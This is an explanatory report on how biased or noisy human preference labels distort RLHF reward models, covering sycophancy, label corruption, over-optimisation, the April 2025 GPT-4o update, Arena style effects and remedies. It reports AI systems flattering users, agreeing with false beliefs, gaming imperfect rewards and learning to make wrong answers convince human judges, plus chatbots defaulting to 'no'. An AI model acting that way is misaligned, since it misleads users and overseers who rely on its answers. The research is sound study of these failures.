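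Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so fawning that they lose 99% of the time. Raters then choose the agreeing answer in 54% of comparisons. The log-odds of winning are 0.41 for the ordinary agreeing answers and −4.6 for the fawning ones, for a weighted average of −0.09, so the reward model scores agreeing answers slightly lower than corrections on average.

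This exception offers little protection, because training can drop the fawning answers and keep the ordinary agreeing ones, which still score higher than corrections. In this example, agreement falls only if η is below about 0.1, and at η = 1 it rises from 30% to 37%. The exception also becomes implausible when a large majority of raters' choices favour agreement. If 90% did, the fawning answers would have to win less than once in a billion billion comparisons to bring the average below zero.

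When the Bradley–Terry model fits the choices badly, the sign of the average log-odds no longer determines whether the reward favours agreement, but a large enough slant in the labels still guarantees that it does. If the model's predictions are off by 2 percentage points on average, and all the probabilities involved lie between 10% and 90%, an average log-odds above 0.22 is enough, which corresponds to raters picking the agreeing answer about 55% of the time.

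### How often reward models favour agreement

Shapira and colleagues measured the slant in three public reward models, all trained on human comparisons. Some of their prompts were general-knowledge questions to which a user had added a mistaken guess. In one, the user asked whether muscle can turn into fat and added, "I think the answer is Yes, but I'm really not sure." In other prompts, the user challenged a chatbot's earlier answer with "Are you sure?" For each prompt, a model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to be accurate.

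On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the reward models gave supportive answers a higher average reward than corrective ones, which would push a chatbot towards the user's mistake. The share was similar for all three models, although the largest had nearly 20 times as many parameters as the smallest.

Besides affecting agreement, the instructions to support the user may have made answers sound warmer or more certain, and the researchers did not control for length or tone. Also, not every prompt contained a false belief. One asked for the model's favourite colour and suggested blue.

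The researchers then tested whether the slant predicts how optimisation changes a chatbot's answers. They divided the prompts by whether the reward model favoured agreement or correction, had a different chatbot write N answers to each prompt, and kept the answer the reward model scored highest. As N grew, the selected answers agreed with the user more often in the first group and less often in the second, as the theory predicts. Because the same reward model divided the prompts and selected the answers, a completely different result would have been surprising. But the slant had been measured on answers that another model was instructed to write, so the test shows that it carries over to ordinary answers. The chatbot also agreed with users more often after reinforcement learning than before it, though this compares only one pair of models.

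The researchers also conjecture, but did not test, that the slant comes from raters who share the user's misconception and so prefer answers that repeat it. If so, labels should be most slanted when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers.

### A penalty for agreement

The theory leads to a simple correction, which is to subtract a penalty λ from the reward of any answer that endorses a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from increasing agreement:

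$$\lambda = \max\left(0,\ \frac{1}{\eta}\,\log\frac{\text{average } e^{\eta r} \text{ among agreeing answers}}{\text{average } e^{\eta r} \text{ among corrections}}\right)$$

In the worked example, the penalty is (1/4) × log 7.39, or 0.5, which cancels the agreeing answer's lead. This penalty changes the trained chatbot less than any other way of preventing an increase, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

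The penalty only returns agreement to its starting level of 30%. Training on labels without the pull would have lowered it to 5%. Reaching 5% with a penalty would take one of 1.0, the full size of the pull, and a developer can't work out that number from the labels.

The penalty also requires software that recognises when a user's belief is false and when an answer endorses it. Polite neutrality is hard to distinguish from mild agreement, and a chatbot trained against such software may learn to agree in ways the software misses. Calculating a separate penalty for every prompt would take a lot of computation, so the researchers also derive a single penalty for all prompts, which limits agreement only on average. They did not test either version. They cite earlier work by Papadatos and Freedman, who reduced sycophancy in best-of-N selection by subtracting an agreement score from the reward.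 Nobody has shown that the smallest possible penalty preserves more of the chatbot's other qualities than a cruder one would.

### What random errors do instead

Random errors weaken the learned reward but do not point it in a new direction. If a fraction f of the labels flip at random, a true preference p appears in the data as

$$p' = f + (1 - 2f)\,p$$

When 30% of labels are flipped, an 80% preference appears as 62% in the data. The example about agreement has the same 62% split, but here the majority is still right.

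| True preference | Preference after 30% flips | Reward gap before | Reward gap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 52% | 0.20 | 0.08 |
| 80% | 62% | 1.39 | 0.49 |
| 99% | 70% | 4.60 | 0.83 |

The order of the answers stays the same in every row, and would do so until half the labels were wrong. The gaps shrink, the widest ones most of all, so the reward model is much less able to tell a slightly better answer from a vastly better one. It also takes more labels to establish which answer is ahead, about nine times as many for the 80% preference. In a simulation described in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), random error changed 33.6% of 300,000 labels, and the scaling trend found with perfect labels still held, though the fit was slightly looser. The paper suggests that more comparisons are needed for the errors to average out.

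Label errors that follow a pattern are worse than random ones. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) compares the two at equal error rates, using direct preference optimisation on the HH-RLHF data. One set of runs flipped labels at random, and the other flipped them depending on the length of the answers. The table shows how often the trained model ranked test pairs correctly, when guessing would give 50%.

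| Labels flipped | Random flips | Flips that depend on length |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 63.3% | 63.3% |
| 10% | 62.3% | 51.7% |
| 20% | 62.9% | 54.3% |
| 30% | 58.5% | 54.3% |
| 40% | 57.0% | 52.0% |

Flipping 10% of labels according to length did more damage than flipping 40% at random. The figures are noisy (flipping 20% by length did less harm than flipping 10%), so small differences mean little, but the gap between length-based and random flipping is large. *When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) likewise reports that two common training methods deteriorate rapidly when the chance of a flip depends on the example.

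Some consistent errors are harmless, however. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that a reward that is too high by the same amount for every answer still ranks the answers correctly. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), a uniform shift in how raters used a graded scale barely affected the reward model. Replacing a quarter of the labels with random ones lowered the model's accuracy on a standard test to 80%, and replacing three quarters lowered it to 72%. A bias does harm when it favours some answers over others, and it does the most harm when it favours a feature that training can easily increase, such as length.

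### Wu's corrupted labels

Wu studied random flips in more detail by training two reward models, one built on DeBERTa (86 million parameters) and the other on Gemma (2 billion), on about 160,000 pairs from HH-RLHF. Wu reversed 0%, 10%, 20%, 30% or 50% of the training labels, then tested both models on 8,552 pairs with their original labels.

Flipping 16.3% of labels halved the average reward gap between chosen and rejected answers for DeBERTa; for Gemma, it took 32.6%. Accuracy changed much less. DeBERTa's accuracy fell by 0.9 percentage points with 10% of labels flipped, 2.5 with 20%, 4.5 with 30% and 17.4 with 50%, where it reached chance. This is roughly what would be expected from the arithmetic of flipped labels, since accuracy depends only on which answer gets the higher reward.

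Wu describes accuracy as virtually unchanged. That is fair at 10% corruption but understates the change at 30%, where the model had lost about a quarter of its advantage over guessing. Developers would also find the problem harder to detect than Wu did, because their test labels usually come from the same raters as their training labels. A low score could therefore mean bad labels, difficult questions or a weak model. Wu found that statistical tests could detect even 10% corruption, but the tests required several retrained models or a reference known to be clean.

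A smaller gap matters because reinforcement learning responds to the size of rewards. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) found in experiments that a chatbot's improvement was closely related to how widely the reward model's scores varied across its answers, and that accuracy alone could be a poor predictor of improvement. Two reward models with nearly equal accuracy can therefore produce different results. A developer could compensate by raising η, but that would also strengthen any biases in the reward model.

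Those biases may grow as the labels get noisier. In Wu's DeBERTa model trained on clean labels, the correlation between an answer's length and its reward was 0.16. With 30% of labels flipped, it was 0.29. With 50% flipped, the labels contained no information about quality, yet the rank correlation between length and reward was still 0.39. When the labels contain little information about quality, the reward model seems to rely more on simple features of the text, so random errors in the labels can lead to a consistent bias in the reward.

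Wu also flipped 30% of the labels selectively. Flipping labels on the pairs with the widest reward gaps left most of the signal intact, while flipping them on the closest pairs nearly destroyed it. If real errors are concentrated on close calls, as seems likely, they could do much more damage than random flips. But the result is puzzling, because a label that contradicts a gap of 3 carries a penalty of 3.05 in training, compared with 0.69 for a pair with no gap, so flips on the clear pairs should distort the reward model more. Wu suggests that reward models learn disproportionately from close pairs, but did not test this. Until someone repeats the result, it is the least secure of Wu's findings.

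Finally, Wu tested whether corrupted labels affected the answers a user would see. A chatbot wrote 64 answers to each of 200 prompts, each corrupted reward model selected the answer it scored highest, and the clean reward model scored that selection. Selecting with the clean model raised the average score by 0.335. The gain shrank as corruption increased and was zero when half the labels were reversed. Every reward model, including the one trained on half-reversed labels, gave its selections higher scores as the number of answers to choose from grew. This would happen even if the scores were random, because the highest of 64 numbers tends to exceed the highest of two, but a developer who tracked only those scores would see steady progress.

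Wu simulated all this corruption, and the real rate of such errors is unknown. Wu estimates the error already present in HH-RLHF at 10–15%, citing the 63% agreement between Anthropic's researchers and its raters. But if both groups erred equally often and independently, 63% agreement would imply an error rate of about 25% in each. If they disagreed only because they wanted different things, there would be no errors.

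### Over-optimising a learned reward

In the example about agreement, the reward model predicts the raters' preferences perfectly, so the problem comes from the raters. Real reward models also make mistakes about what raters would prefer, and training steers the AI system towards outputs that the reward model overrates. This leads to over-optimisation, in which the learned reward keeps rising while the quality it is meant to measure stops improving and often falls.

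*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) shows how training can enlarge a slant, using an example with three answers. The starting model gives a good answer (quality 0.9) 49% of the time, a mediocre one (0.6) 49% of the time and a bad one (0.4) 2% of the time. The learned reward is 60% true quality and 40% a misleading score. If the misleading score is 1 for the bad answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54 for the good answer, 0.36 for the mediocre one and 0.64 for the bad one.

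| η | Average learned reward | Average true quality | Share of bad answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.45 | 0.74 | 2% |
| 10 | 0.53 | 0.82 | 9% |
| 20 | 0.56 | 0.78 | 23% |
| 40 | 0.61 | 0.55 | 69% |
| 100 | 0.64 | 0.40 | almost 100% |

At first, training mostly replaces mediocre answers with good ones. Once few mediocre answers are left, it can raise the reward further only by replacing good answers with bad ones that score higher. An audit of the starting model's answers would probably miss this problem, because these bad answers are rare at that stage and the reward tracks quality well on mediocre and good ones.

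Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured this pattern in 2022. They used a large reward model in place of human raters, trained smaller reward models on its labels, and optimised against the smaller ones. The gap between the smaller models' scores and the large model's scores grew predictably with the strength of optimisation. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, reports that the pattern has since appeared in direct preference optimisation and in selection among finished answers, and that it can begin before the first pass through the training data is complete.

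Rubrics do not prevent this either. In one run described in *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a model trained on medical questions improved for about 240 steps on both the rubric score used in training and a separate, harder test. The test score then peaked at 31.2% and declined, while the training score kept rising to 72%.

Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, describe four ways true quality can change as methods such as best-of-N select more strongly on an imperfect reward. It may keep improving, improve and then decline, decline from the start, or decline and then improve. They compare the second case to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder is often the one who most overestimated the item's value. Likewise, the top-scoring answer out of many is often one that the reward model has overrated.

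If true quality changes direction no more than once as the learned score rises, then the average quality of the best of N answers, chosen by that score, also changes direction at most once as N grows. Their theorem is stated for any true reward, which is too strong. Suppose an answer whose score is at percentile u (from 0 to 1) has a true quality of u − u⁵ + u⁵⁰. The average quality of the best of N is then 0.43 at N = 3, 0.41 at N = 10 and 0.70 at N = 100, so it changes direction twice. A developer who stops raising N at the first decline may stop too early.

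Developers often respond to over-optimisation by collecting new labels on the trained chatbot's answers and retraining the reward model. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested four rounds of this with small models, again using a larger reward model in place of raters. Their penalty for drifting from the starting model was very weak, equivalent to an η of 10,000, although training stopped long before it could reach the ideal end point. In the first round, true reward collapsed once the chatbot had moved far from its starting point, but by the fourth round it stayed positive at that distance. Keeping the labels from every round worked best. Most of the gains came in the first three rounds, and some over-optimisation remained at the end. Chatbots that had already over-optimised were hard to correct with further training, so restarting from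 the original model each round was safer.

New labels helped in this experiment because the simulated rater was right by definition, so each round corrected some of the reward model's mistakes. Human raters who favour agreement would favour it in every round, so their new labels would have the same slant. If a developer asked them to compare the original chatbot with the trained one, which agrees with false beliefs 76% of the time, they would probably prefer the trained one, and the developer would record an improvement.

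## Evidence from trained and deployed models

According to the mathematics, training should amplify a bias in human feedback. Researchers can check this in finished models, but it is hard to trace a chatbot's bias to its source. The model may have picked up human biases during pretraining, when it learned to predict an enormous quantity of human-written text before any rater was involved.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

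On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. It flattered users and, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday 27 April, the company could see there was a problem, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

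OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published the next day, attributed the model's sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. The longer account, published on 2 May, explains that OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the answer, and that the weights given to them shape the result. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. It believes that these changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

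A small change in the weights of the reward signals can change which answer gets the higher total reward. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the main signal scores an honest answer 0.5 higher than a flattering one, and the thumbs signal scores the flattering answer 1.0 higher. The honest answer gets the higher total reward only if the thumbs signal carries less than a third of the total weight.

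OpenAI released the new version after its standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy among its release checks and went with the users. Such user trials measure thumbs-up rates, side-by-side choices and patterns of use, so a liking for flattery would distort both the trials and the new reward signal in the same way.

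OpenAI's accounts are good evidence about the dates, the new signal and the decision to release, because the company knows these facts first-hand and they reflect badly on it. They are weaker evidence about the cause. OpenAI calls its explanation an early assessment, says only that user feedback "likely" amplified the shift, and names several changes made at the same time. It has not published a training run that omitted only the thumbs signal. The accounts also differ on the signal itself, as the earlier one presents thumbs data as a normal part of training, while the later one describes an additional reward. Both can be true if OpenAI had previously used the data in some other way, but outsiders can't tell how much changed. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee, believed it was the first reward of this kind, and *GPT-4o sycophancy post mortem* quotes him calling any use of thumbs-up data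 risky.

The episode also says more about users, who judge answers to their own questions, than about paid raters.

### Judges with three minutes

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) ran a controlled experiment to test whether training makes wrong answers more convincing. They used two tasks with answer keys. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the programming task, it wrote a program to solve a problem.

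The team trained the reading model twice, once with a reward model based on Arena votes and once with one based on people's judgements of similar arguments. No large set of human judgements existed for programming. In a pilot, people had checked a program with two or three simple tests, so the team rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests. This reward matched human verdicts almost as well as one person's verdicts matched another's (correlations of 0.59 and 0.63).

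People then judged outputs from before and after training without knowing which was which. The 35 readers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes per question. The 10 programmers, all students, had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgements.

| Task and source of reward | Change in approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong outputs judged correct |
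|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% to 48.2% | 46.7% to 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% to 58.5% | 41.0% to 65.1% |
| Programming, two easy tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% to 45.7% | 29.6% to 47.9% |

The outputs were hardly more correct after training. In the second row, the judges ended up doing worse than chance. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the trained model's code, so the judges had not become lazier. Error rates rose for at least 71% of the judges in every version, so the result did not come from a few gullible people.

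Wen and colleagues also trained models with a reward for actual correctness. These models gave more correct answers and misled judges far less often when they were wrong. Since little besides the reward changed, the comparison suggests that the flawed reward was responsible for the misleading answers, rather than reinforcement learning in general.

### A dispute over the training

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since seriously criticised the experiment in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They inspected the code and found that the reading model was seldom given enough of the passage to answer. The training software cut each passage off after about 480 tokens (word fragments), although the passages averaged about 5,000. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the shortened passages as lacking the information needed. The reward model received none of the passage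 at all. Under these conditions, training could hardly make the model's answers more accurate, though it could still make them more convincing.

Chandna and colleagues repeated the version based on Arena votes, this time using full passages, a newer model and a few other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training; in the original, it had stayed near 50%. When the newer model was trained with the shortened passages, accuracy remained close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore explains most, but not all, of the failure to learn.

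The researchers did not repeat the part with human judges or retrain the programming model. In the programming experiment, the software had cut short roughly a third of the problems, but the researchers would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect.

In its reply, which appears in *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, the original team argues that shortened inputs are common in practice, and that hiding the passage from the reward model imitates raters who have no time to check long documents. The point about raters is fair, since a 5,000-token passage takes about 15 minutes to read and the judges had three minutes. Withholding the passage from the model that has to answer the question is much harder to defend, and few developers would do it on purpose.

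The human results still show that these models fooled judges more easily. But they fit a narrower conclusion than the paper's title suggests: training on a reward that cannot detect errors makes errors more persuasive, at least when the model has little chance of learning the right answer. When the model can learn the right answer, giving that answer may be the easier way to score well. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead, and that user feedback has had this effect in real products.

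*Machine Bullshit* (2025) similarly reports that evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of a model's answers after RLHF. On one of the paper's benchmarks, empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and misleading uses of true statements also became more common.

### Leaderboards built on votes

Public leaderboards provide evidence on a far larger scale. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) explains that votes on Arena suit research because voters don't know which models they are judging, the site picks the pair, and many models stay unchanged while the public judges them for months. The votes are a limited natural experiment, however, because nobody assigns the length or layout of responses at random.

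Statisticians can partly correct for the effect of style on ratings by adding weighted differences in style to the Bradley–Terry model, much as Sharma and colleagues did with the features of answers in HH-RLHF. Each rating then estimates how well the chatbot would do if both answers had the same style.

Arena began adjusting its rankings for style in August 2024. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang found in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena* that length mattered much more than headings, lists or bold type. With style controlled, the small models GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B rose. The adjusted ranking has been Arena's default since May 2025. The rival leaderboard described in Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) also controls for how long each answer took to load.

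The French government's site publishes both versions of its ranking. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) reports these positions, out of 112 models, recorded on 27 July 2026.

| Model | Rank by votes alone | Rank with style controlled |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 | 47 | 1 |
| Mistral Medium 2508 | 2 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 4 | 4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 5 | 12 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 15 | 27 |

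These moves are large, but each style feature has a modest effect on a single vote. In 137,113 votes, an answer with one standard deviation more bold type than its rival had 19% better odds of winning, after controlling for the models and other formatting. That would raise an even chance of winning from 50% to 54%. With further controls for length and language, the odds were 11% better. A more varied vocabulary was associated with 17% better odds, and greater length with 8%. Small advantages move models a long way because they recur in almost every answer a model gives and because many models have similar ratings.

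A model's rank also depends on which controls are used. In the team's own analysis, controlling for formatting alone moved GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th, while controlling for length and language as well moved it to 2nd. With all the controls, 36 of 116 models moved by at least ten places.

Zilinskas and colleagues tested whether the adjusted ranking is more accurate by comparing each ranking with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks. Over the 38 models in both, the rank correlation was 0.72 for votes alone, 0.70 with formatting controlled and 0.64 with everything controlled. The drop from 0.72 to 0.70 is well within chance, and GPT-5.3 and Mistral Medium were not among the 38, but nothing in these results suggests that controlling for style makes the ranking a better measure of ability. Better models may also use more formatting, in which case the adjustment removes some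 real quality along with the bias.

Two patterns suggest that part of the effect may come from voters using bold type as a shortcut for judging answers. Bold type was associated with 7% higher odds of winning the vote among people who had continued the conversation before voting, compared with 30% among those who voted after a single answer. People who continued may have read more closely, but they may also differ in other ways. The association was largest for questions about politics and law, where checking an answer is slow, and among the smallest for education and business, though the estimates for single topics are too imprecise to rely on.

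Screen position had no effect on the French site, where the left-hand answer won 49.9% of the time. Since March 2026, Arena has turned a tenth of its ordinary one-model chats into comparisons midway. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) reports that voters in these comparisons did favour the answer on the left, and that a model had an advantage if its maker had also supplied the earlier part of the chat. Arena now corrects for both effects, but the changelog does not give their size. People interrupted mid-task may be more inclined to take the nearest or most familiar option.

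### Models trained on their own votes

Votes can also become training data. In an October 2026 experiment, *RSI Arena* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), ten AI agents, including GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 3.8 Flash, each trained a chatbot from the same base model. Visitors to a website and a conference compared the chatbots. Each agent then received the 213 to 276 comparisons that involved its own chatbot and had three more days to improve it.

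In the first round, the longer answer won 72% of decisive votes. Its share was 57% when it was less than 1.2 times as long as its rival, and 81% when it was more than 6.7 times as long. Some of this reflects quality, since the three lowest-rated chatbots often gave very short or forced answers. The fitted style weights varied a good deal:

| Feature | Arena, 2024 | First round, 2026 | Second round, 2026 |
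|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| List items | 0.03 | 0.29 | 0.22 |
| Headings | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.12 |
| Bold type | 0.02 | 0.22 | −0.01 |

With a weight of 0.39, an answer that is one standard deviation longer has a 60% chance of winning instead of 50%. The 2026 columns are based on only 795 and 1,096 votes, so some of the variation is due to chance. The true weight for length in the first round could plausibly have been zero. Even so, a developer should be wary of using a style correction estimated from someone else's voters.

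After training on the votes, eight of the ten chatbots came closer to a reference model made by NVIDIA in ratings that controlled for style. The median gain was 28 rating points, enough to turn an even contest into 54–46. Scores on ability benchmarks barely changed, and the chatbots that gained most with voters were not the ones that gained most on benchmarks.

The chatbot trained by DeepSeek V4.1 Flash gained the most, and its typical answer grew from 61 tokens to 508. This suggests that the model learned a human preference for length, but only five of the ten chatbots wrote longer answers than before. The one trained by GPT-6 Astra cut its typical answer from 519 tokens to 305 and stayed level with the reference model. A preference for length in the votes did not automatically produce longer answers, perhaps because the agents could choose how to use the votes and could add other data.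 Huang and colleagues also had no comparison group that trained for three more days without votes, so the gains may have partly come from the extra training.

### Biases in the models' own decisions

Raters might directly reward flattery and long answers. Chatbots might also make the errors of judgement that psychologists find in people, such as anchoring and framing effects, when making their own choices.

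Researchers test models for cognitive biases much as psychologists test people, by giving them two versions of a question. In one test described in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky, 2025), the first version asks the model to choose an allocation level. The second asks the same question, but first asks whether the model intends to allocate more than 74%. If this anchor raises the model's answers, the model gets a positive score, up to 1. A score near 0 means no consistent bias, and a negative score means the model's answers moved in the opposite direction from people's.

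In 2024, the same three researchers and Nir Rosenfeld had reported that models often show stronger biases after instruction tuning, in which developers train a base model on example requests paired with good answers. This suggested that the later training caused the biases.

In a study published in PNAS in 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder gave chatbots and samples of Americans the same moral dilemmas. The chatbots showed a stronger omission bias than the people did, which means treating harm caused by acting as worse than equal harm caused by doing nothing. *CogBias* (2026) notes that this could matter when a model recommends for or against a medical treatment.

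Unlike the human participants, most of the chatbots also leaned towards answering "no", whatever the question. Such a model answers "no" both when asked whether a nurse should report a colleague and when asked whether she should keep quiet, so rewording the question reverses its advice. Cheung and colleagues compared models with and without the training that turns them into chatbots, and concluded that this training was the likely source of both biases. *OMIT the Action* (2026) has since set out to measure omission bias independently of how the question is framed.

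The models' tendency to say no is hard to explain as simple copying of their raters, since people didn't show it. Raters may instead have preferred cautious answers, and training may have turned that preference into a habit of saying no. Examples written to make the models safe could also have produced this habit, without any bias among raters.

### Pretraining or later training

Itzhak and colleagues disputed that later training is the main source of models' cognitive biases. They began with two base models, OLMo and T5, that instruction tuning had changed in different ways.

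| Bias | OLMo before | OLMo after | T5 before | T5 after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overvaluing certain outcomes | 0.00 | −0.13 | 0.09 | 0.17 |
| Judging valid arguments by belief | 0.04 | −0.32 | −0.03 | 0.50 |
| Judging invalid arguments by belief | 0.00 | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.39 |

The developers of the two models had used different instruction data, so either the data or the base model could explain the contrast. The researchers therefore trained each base model three times on each dataset, with different random settings each time, and scored the 12 resulting models on 32 biases.

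Models that shared a base model resembled each other more than models that shared instruction data did. Grouping the models by base model scored 0.10 on a measure of fit with a maximum of 1, compared with 0.03 for grouping by instruction data and 0.01 for grouping at random. On the two biases where the original models had moved in opposite directions, most of the models built on OLMo moved in the same direction as the original OLMo model, whichever data they were trained on. Publicly available versions of Llama 2 and Mistral showed the same pattern.

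Itzhak and colleagues conclude that cognitive biases come mainly from pretraining, but their design shows only why patterns of bias differ between models, not why the biases are large. If one base model scored 0.0 and 0.1 on two biases, another scored 0.1 and 0.0, and tuning on any instruction dataset added 0.4 to every score, the tuned models would still group by base model even though tuning had produced most of the bias. The scores in the paper's table roughly follow this pattern, with values close to zero before tuning and as high as 0.53 after it. The grouping score of 0.10 is also low, which leaves much of the variation unexplained. OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so some differences between them may not come from their pretraining text.

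The findings therefore conflict less than they first appear to. Pretraining seems to determine much of the direction of a model's biases, and later training seems to affect their strength. Comparing a model before and after the later training measures that strength, but this method also has a weakness, because base models answer questions poorly and a model that answers erratically will score near zero whether or not it has absorbed the bias.

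Neither design isolates the effect of human preferences. The instruction data in the swap experiment consisted of requests with answers to imitate, not choices between answers, and finished chatbots have usually been trained on both. To attribute a bias to raters, a researcher would need to start from one model, keep the prompts and the amount of training fixed, and change only the preference labels. The correct-reward comparison by Wen and colleagues comes closest, but it concerns persuasive errors. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent test for anchoring or framing in a leading model of 2026. Researchers could at least run the standard bias tests on the chatbots that Huang and colleagues have released from before and after training on votes.

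## Tests of remedies

Developers can try to limit bias when they collect labels, prepare raters or train the reward model. They can also replace the raters or help them judge. Researchers have tested remedies of all these kinds, but mostly on small tasks, with simulated raters or a few dozen people.

### Collecting the labels

The easiest remedy is to randomize which side of the screen each answer appears on. Suppose answer A is better than answer B by 1 on the reward scale, and raters have a bias that adds 0.8 to whichever answer is on the left. A's effective lead is then 1.8 when it is on the left and 0.2 when it is on the right.

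| Where A appears | A's share of choices | Fitted gap |
|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 86% | 1.8 |
| Always on the right | 55% | 0.2 |
| On a random side | 70% | 0.87 |
| Anywhere, if raters had no pull | 73% | 1 |

When the developer randomizes the sides, A wins 70% of comparisons instead of 73%. The bias now slightly weakens the signal, so the developer needs about a third more labels to be equally sure that A is ahead. A developer who also records the sides can recover the true gap, which is the average of 1.8 and 0.2, or 1. Half the difference between them is the pull of 0.8.

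Randomising which side each answer appears on cancels a bias towards one side, because the bias then favours each answer equally often. It doesn't correct a preference for length, which favours the longer answer wherever it appears. For example, in a logistic model of choice, if the shorter answer is better by 0.5 and length adds 0.8 to the longer one's score, the longer one wins 57% of comparisons on either side. Randomising sides also doesn't correct preferences for confident wording, neat layout or agreement with the user.

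Repeating some items can reveal a bias, though it does not remove it. Ghafouri and colleagues recommend showing an item again in a later session to find answers from people with no opinion, and rewording it to find preferences that depend on the wording. Changing the order can expose raters who settle for the first acceptable answer. In their own small survey, about 13% of participants gave inconsistent scores to equivalent texts with slightly different wording. Repeats do not expose a rater who consistently misreads a word such as "helpful"; that takes interviews or statistical comparisons between groups of raters.

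Asking raters to repeat comparisons costs money, but Ghafouri and colleagues argue that repeating a small subset would already be useful. This is true for measuring consistency across a whole dataset. Repeating 500 of 10,000 comparisons adds 5% to the cost, and if raters reverse their choices on 20% of the repeats, the developer can estimate the overall reversal rate to within about 3.5 percentage points. A small subset is much less useful for judging individual raters, because someone who reverses two choices out of five could have a true rate anywhere from 5% to 85%. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether removing inconsistent raters, or giving them less weight, produces a better reward model.

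A "no preference" button might keep some non-attitudes out of the data. In surveys, adding a "don't know" option can greatly change the distribution of answers. In the earlier example, random clicking by 30% of raters cut the better answer's share from 73% to 66%. The share would return to 73% if exactly those raters pressed the button instead. That is unlikely, because raters paid per item can also use the button to skip long comparisons. The developer would then lose labels mainly on hard pairs, where careful judgement is most valuable.

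The developer must also decide what to do with ties, which made up 31% of the choices in the Alpaca experiment. Dropping them discards the information that two answers are about equally good. Training the reward model to predict an even split keeps that information, but treats "I can't tell" as "they are equal". Separate buttons for these two responses would distinguish them, but would make the screen more complicated.

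Survey researchers have worked on such problems for decades. D'Alonzo, Kreuter and Booth (2026) argue in *Helpful, Harmless, Honest?* that developers who collect preference labels are in effect running a survey but fall short of the standards of survey research. Among other faults, developers do not properly define the population that raters should represent or establish that their questions measure what they are meant to measure.

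### Preparing the raters

Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried to change how people judge, whereas most researchers who find a mismatch between raters and the choice formula try to improve the formula. Their participants compared short stretches of a vehicle's route across a grid, where each move subtracted 1 point, a coin added 1 and reaching the destination added 50.

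Suppose the vehicle starts five moves from its destination. On one route it makes three moves towards it, for −3 points. On another it makes three moves the wrong way and collects two coins, for −1. The second route has the higher score so far, but the first can end with a total of 45 and the second with only 41. The usual formula for such tasks assumes that people judge routes by the points so far, but participants who had no special instructions tended to look ahead to the possible total.

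The researchers tried to move people towards each way of judging.

| What the researchers changed | People per group | Towards adding up points | Towards looking ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Showed the relevant score for each route | 39–43 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught people to calculate it | 10 | Clear shift | Clear shift |
| Taught it on one task, tested on another | 10 | Clear shift | No shift |
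| Reworded the question | 9 | Small shift | No clear shift |

Showing people the score requires the true reward, which developers do not have, so this test demonstrates only that people can be influenced. Teaching people is more practical, but what they learned about looking ahead did not carry over to a new task. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect that doing the calculation while learning new rules exhausted people. There may also have been little room for improvement, since people already looked ahead without being taught.

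The rewording replaced "Which path do you prefer?" with "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" In a later version, where tunnels sent the vehicle to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" moved people significantly towards a different rule from the one the researchers intended. Developers would therefore have to test a new wording before relying on it.

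Closer agreement with the formula usually produced a better learned reward. But although people trained to add up points followed the formula well, the rewards learned from their choices led to good behaviour less often than those learned from untrained people's choices. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to a limit on what comparisons of point totals can reveal about the reward.

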